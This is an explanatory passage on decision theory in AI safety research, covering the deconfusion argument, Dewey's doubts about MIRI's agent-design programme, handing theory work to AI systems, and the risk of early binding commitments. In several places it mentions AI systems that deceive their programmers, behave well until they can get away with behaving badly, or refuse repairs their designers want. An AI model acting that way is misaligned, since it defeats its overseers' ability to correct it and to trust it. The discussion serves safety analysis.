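The radio is only a mild warning about testing, because a closer look at the output was enough to expose it. The working oscillators are more troubling. Bird and Layzell report that some of them stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them. They would have passed any test that used the oscilloscope, but they failed when he unplugged it.

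The example is a better argument for explaining the particular system than for defining the problem. Layzell knew exactly what an oscillator was, but even after probing the circuits he couldn't explain how they worked. Similarly, an exact definition of a good decision wouldn't tell a developer why her system decides as it does, though it would help her to recognise a bad decision, just as Layzell could tell that a radio was the wrong result. However, philosophers still disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake, whereas nobody disputes what an oscillator is.

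### Theory as a cure for confusion

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a different reason for the work. CDT and EDT both give strange advice in some cases, which suggests to him that people misunderstand something basic about decisions, perhaps even what makes a decision right. He says the institute was never mainly worried that engineers would build CDT into a machine. He doesn't mind if a system learns to reason well without having been designed to, as long as it is safe and people can still see the properties that make it safe.

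Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this the argument from *deconfusion*. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared building safe AI without such understanding to building a Moon rocket without calculus or Newtonian physics. On this view, it doesn't matter whether any developer plans to build a CDT agent. The disadvantage is that it is hard to tell when people have become unconfused enough.

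Deconfusion is one of four arguments that Rice and Manheim distinguish for "highly reliable agent design", a programme that includes decision theory and logical induction. They collected most of the objections in this table from critics.

| Argument | What the research has to provide | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidental utility** | Some insight that helps with safety | It may also help people build dangerous systems sooner |
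| **Deconfusion** | A much clearer understanding of agents, with or without an exact theory | A loose understanding may be too weak to build on, and other research may also reduce confusion |
| **Precise specification** | A theory exact enough to build a safe system from scratch | No such theory may exist, or it may be too costly to apply |
| **Prediction** | A theory that predicts roughly what any system will do | The same objections, against a more ambitious goal |

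The first argument is the easiest to defend. For example, understanding better how copies of a model reason about each other would help a developer who has them check one another's work. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has argued that decision theory can reveal the dangers of flawed decision-making. He has also said that he stopped working on decision theory partly because the work might do more to speed up AI than to make it safer.

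The other three arguments claim much more, since each holds that people can't make very capable systems safe without this research. Rice and Manheim use logical symbols to separate the last two. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people understand AI system *x* well enough to predict roughly what it will do. The two arguments then require theories that make these claims true:

$$\text{precise specification: } \exists x\,P(x) \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \forall x\,P(x)$$

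Precise specification needs only one advanced system that people understand, and they can design it however they like. Prediction has to cover every system, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody can follow. This difference matters more now that developers have invested so heavily in neural networks. A theory for specification might give them a safer design, but they would be reluctant to adopt it. They could apply a predictive theory to the systems they already have, though it would be far harder to find. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has said he is aiming for a predictive theory. Rice and Manheim found nobody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who argued for the work on the grounds that it would lead to such a theory, although some critics seemed to think the institute did.

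Soares and Fallenstein don't fit neatly into one row. Their analogy with Shannon's definition of perfect chess suggests that they want a precise specification. But they conclude their decision theory paper by saying that the immediate goal is to understand the problem of decision-making, which is closer to deconfusion. Showing that real systems can't follow UDT therefore answers only part of their case.

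### A ten per cent chance

The three stronger arguments also assume that other research won't make machine learning safe enough. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, disputed this in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He agreed with the institute that CDT and AIXI are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system whose workings they can't describe well enough to be confident in it.

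Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that the programme, once mature, would significantly help people build safe systems by the time anyone could build advanced ones. He was assuming relatively little other safety research; with a reasonable amount, he lowered his estimate to "around 10%". Both estimates are conditional on the theory reaching maturity, so the chance that work begun in 2017 would help in time must have been lower.

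Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply to the first advanced systems. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped someone design or repair a real AI system. In principle, one might describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method of prediction, but he didn't expect that description to show how the network might fail. He also thought practical approximations might lose most of the properties that made the theory attractive. Lipsey and Lancaster's result about second-best arrangements gives some reason to share that worry.

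He was also influenced by how few AI researchers had taken up the programme. This is weaker evidence, because good work can attract few followers. He was fairly sure that the institute's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and he attributed its small following among philosophers to social factors and poor communication. He thought this explanation worked less well for AI researchers, because those who had reviewed the institute's papers for him seemed to have understood them.

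In a reply to Dewey's post, Nate Soares said he thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He considered the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon a better guide to what basic theory can do. He also denied that every serious flaw would end in disaster. He thought the most likely result was a system that didn't work, and another possibility was a system so plainly unsafe that its developers would know not to release it.

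He worried about choices that seem minor early in a design and become very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that miss the marker and read or write past the end of the text have caused security flaws ever since.

Dewey asked for examples of specific failures the research would prevent. Soares answered that he had several kinds in mind, such as systems that mislead their programmers, but that an open problem rarely corresponds to a single failure. He expected a better understanding of counterfactuals to help with many failures at once, which may be true but gives a funder little to measure.

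### Learning from people instead

Dewey halved his estimate because another approach looked more promising to him. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, so that a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps people had endorsed. Developers could also train the system to notice unfamiliar situations and consult someone before acting.

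He drew on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that such a system wouldn't need to understand people perfectly. A system with only a vague idea of human wishes would still know that the user doesn't want to be killed. A system that is roughly right about what people want will ask them questions and avoid manipulating them, so they can correct its remaining mistakes. One reader warned that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but thought the problems found so far would also affect the institute's approach.

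Later experience gives Dewey some support. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), a blog post, describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. So people have made progress without the finished theory. But the post also describes the improvement as too small to match the rising stakes, and lists resistance to adversaries among the remaining problems. A developer could reasonably trust such a system with ordinary work but not with tasks where one failure would be catastrophic.

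Dewey expected that if a lack of basic understanding causes many unforeseen problems, at least a few would appear in weaker systems, before any system is powerful enough to do great harm. Researchers might then see that they needed the theory. He didn't think this was guaranteed, because a system might behave well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

Rice and Manheim read Shah as doubting that anyone will find a precise theory of rationality, whereas they read Dewey as doubting that the theory would help even if someone found it. Shah also thinks researchers can leave the theory until later, because he expects the first powerful systems to be only moderately more capable than people and thinks researchers can make those safe by working directly on machine learning. The systems could then help finish the theory before anyone builds much more powerful ones.

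He finds it plausible that people will need the theory for those later systems, but also plausible that they won't. His disagreement with Soares and Fallenstein is therefore largely about who should do the work on the theory, and when. His plan depends on there being a period when systems are capable enough to help develop the theory but not yet so powerful that people need it to control them.

### Asking a machine to finish the theory

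Soares and Fallenstein accept that people can leave some of the work to machines. Their example is an automated engineer that could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. It would have no reason to do the job badly, because better vision is useful for most goals. The problem of making systems that let people correct them is at the other extreme. Nobody can safely give this problem, or any other, to a highly intelligent system that has a reason to deceive its programmers.

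Decision theory is harder to delegate than vision, even to an honest system. An engineer can measure whether a program has become better at recognising images, and she can check a proof or a calculation of what EDT recommends. But she has no similar way to check whether EDT is correct. A causal reasoner left to judge for itself would apply the theory it already has, so it might refuse a repair that its designers wanted, as in Retro Blackmail.

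The experiment on Kimi K2.6 shows how this could go wrong with a language model. After the model was trained against its own copies, any decision theory it recommended would have partly reflected what the training had rewarded. The strongest models' unanimous preference for FDT may also come partly from their training, and asking the same models for a better theory wouldn't remove that influence.

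The indirect method that Soares and Fallenstein suggest, in which the system works out what people would have wanted, does avoid one difficulty. A causal reasoner that asks which theory it would gain most by adopting ignores predictions that others have already made from its code. With the indirect method, it only has to forecast what people would conclude, so it could correctly predict that they would choose UDT even if, according to CDT, it should not switch.

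The system would still have to decide what counts as people reflecting well. The same group might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments it heard first, and different groups might never agree. The system would also need a way to decide how long to investigate and whether to act on the answer.

A system that designs a more intelligent successor faces another obstacle. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is hard for a system that relies on formal proof. Such a system could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. But results related to Gödel's theorem show that a consistent system can't prove that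 its own reasoning is sound. Researchers have found partial solutions in simplified models.

Even a system whose goal is to help may not share people's views of what makes beliefs and decisions reasonable. Calling a decision a catastrophic mistake relies on such a view, and no experiment settles which view is right. People can train and test a system on questions with checkable answers, but success there doesn't show that it shares their attitudes on other questions, or the attitudes they would have after careful thought. If its attitudes differ, it would pass them on to the systems it helps to build.

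People may not have to finish the ideal theory first. It may be enough for the first systems to start with roughly the right attitudes and stay open to correction. But it is unclear how close to right those attitudes have to be, and people can't correct a mistake once the system has done something irreversible.

### Commitments made too early

Binding commitments are the clearest danger of this kind. In Slepnev's number game, a player who commits to writing 9 before the other has decided can expect $9. Both players therefore have a reason to commit quickly, but if both commit to 9, the total is too high and they get nothing. A system in a real conflict might face the same pressure to commit before anyone has thought the matter through.

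A forum post from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, makes early commitment look attractive. Almost everyone agrees that a person who can bind herself to refuse a blackmailer should do so before he predicts her choice. The post extends this to a single promise, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. If someone who has made this promise is later threatened, she refuses out of loyalty to her earlier self, and she needn't believe that refusing is rational. The approach is meant to give the same recommendations as FDT, even in a version of MacAskill's bomb case.

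This seems to make delegation easier, because a system that began with CDT could make the promise for itself. It would still be exposed to anyone who had predicted its behavior from its earlier code. The post dismisses this problem for people and nearly all other agents, on the grounds that nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That is convincing for people, but less so for an AI system if its developer keeps every version and someone steals one. The system would also still need a way to reason about agents that are similar but not identical to it, a question the post sets aside.

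A more serious difficulty is that the agent makes this promise before anyone knows exactly what it covers. The post leaves the details to later research. Suppose a system binds itself to do whatever a perfectly wise version of its original self would have wanted, and defines wisdom by the rules of Bayesian reasoning. If it later finds good reasons to reject those rules, the promise still binds it to them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin tried in 2023 to free updateless agents from commitments they had made in ignorance, but according to the post, their method probably doesn't work. If the system can revise its promises, a blackmailer may threaten it in the hope that it will revise this one.

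The promise may not avoid the philosophical questions it was meant to avoid. The same series includes *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, and its introduction, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, says the full version of these ideas makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which are claims about what fundamentally exists. If so, a system asked to complete the theory would also have to take a position on such claims, and its developers could not test whether it had chosen well.

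Developers can limit the danger without answering any of these questions by keeping a system from making binding commitments until people better understand what it would be committing to. The system then stays open to the kinds of blackmail that a commitment would prevent. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how soon other parties will be able to predict such systems well enough to gain from threatening them.
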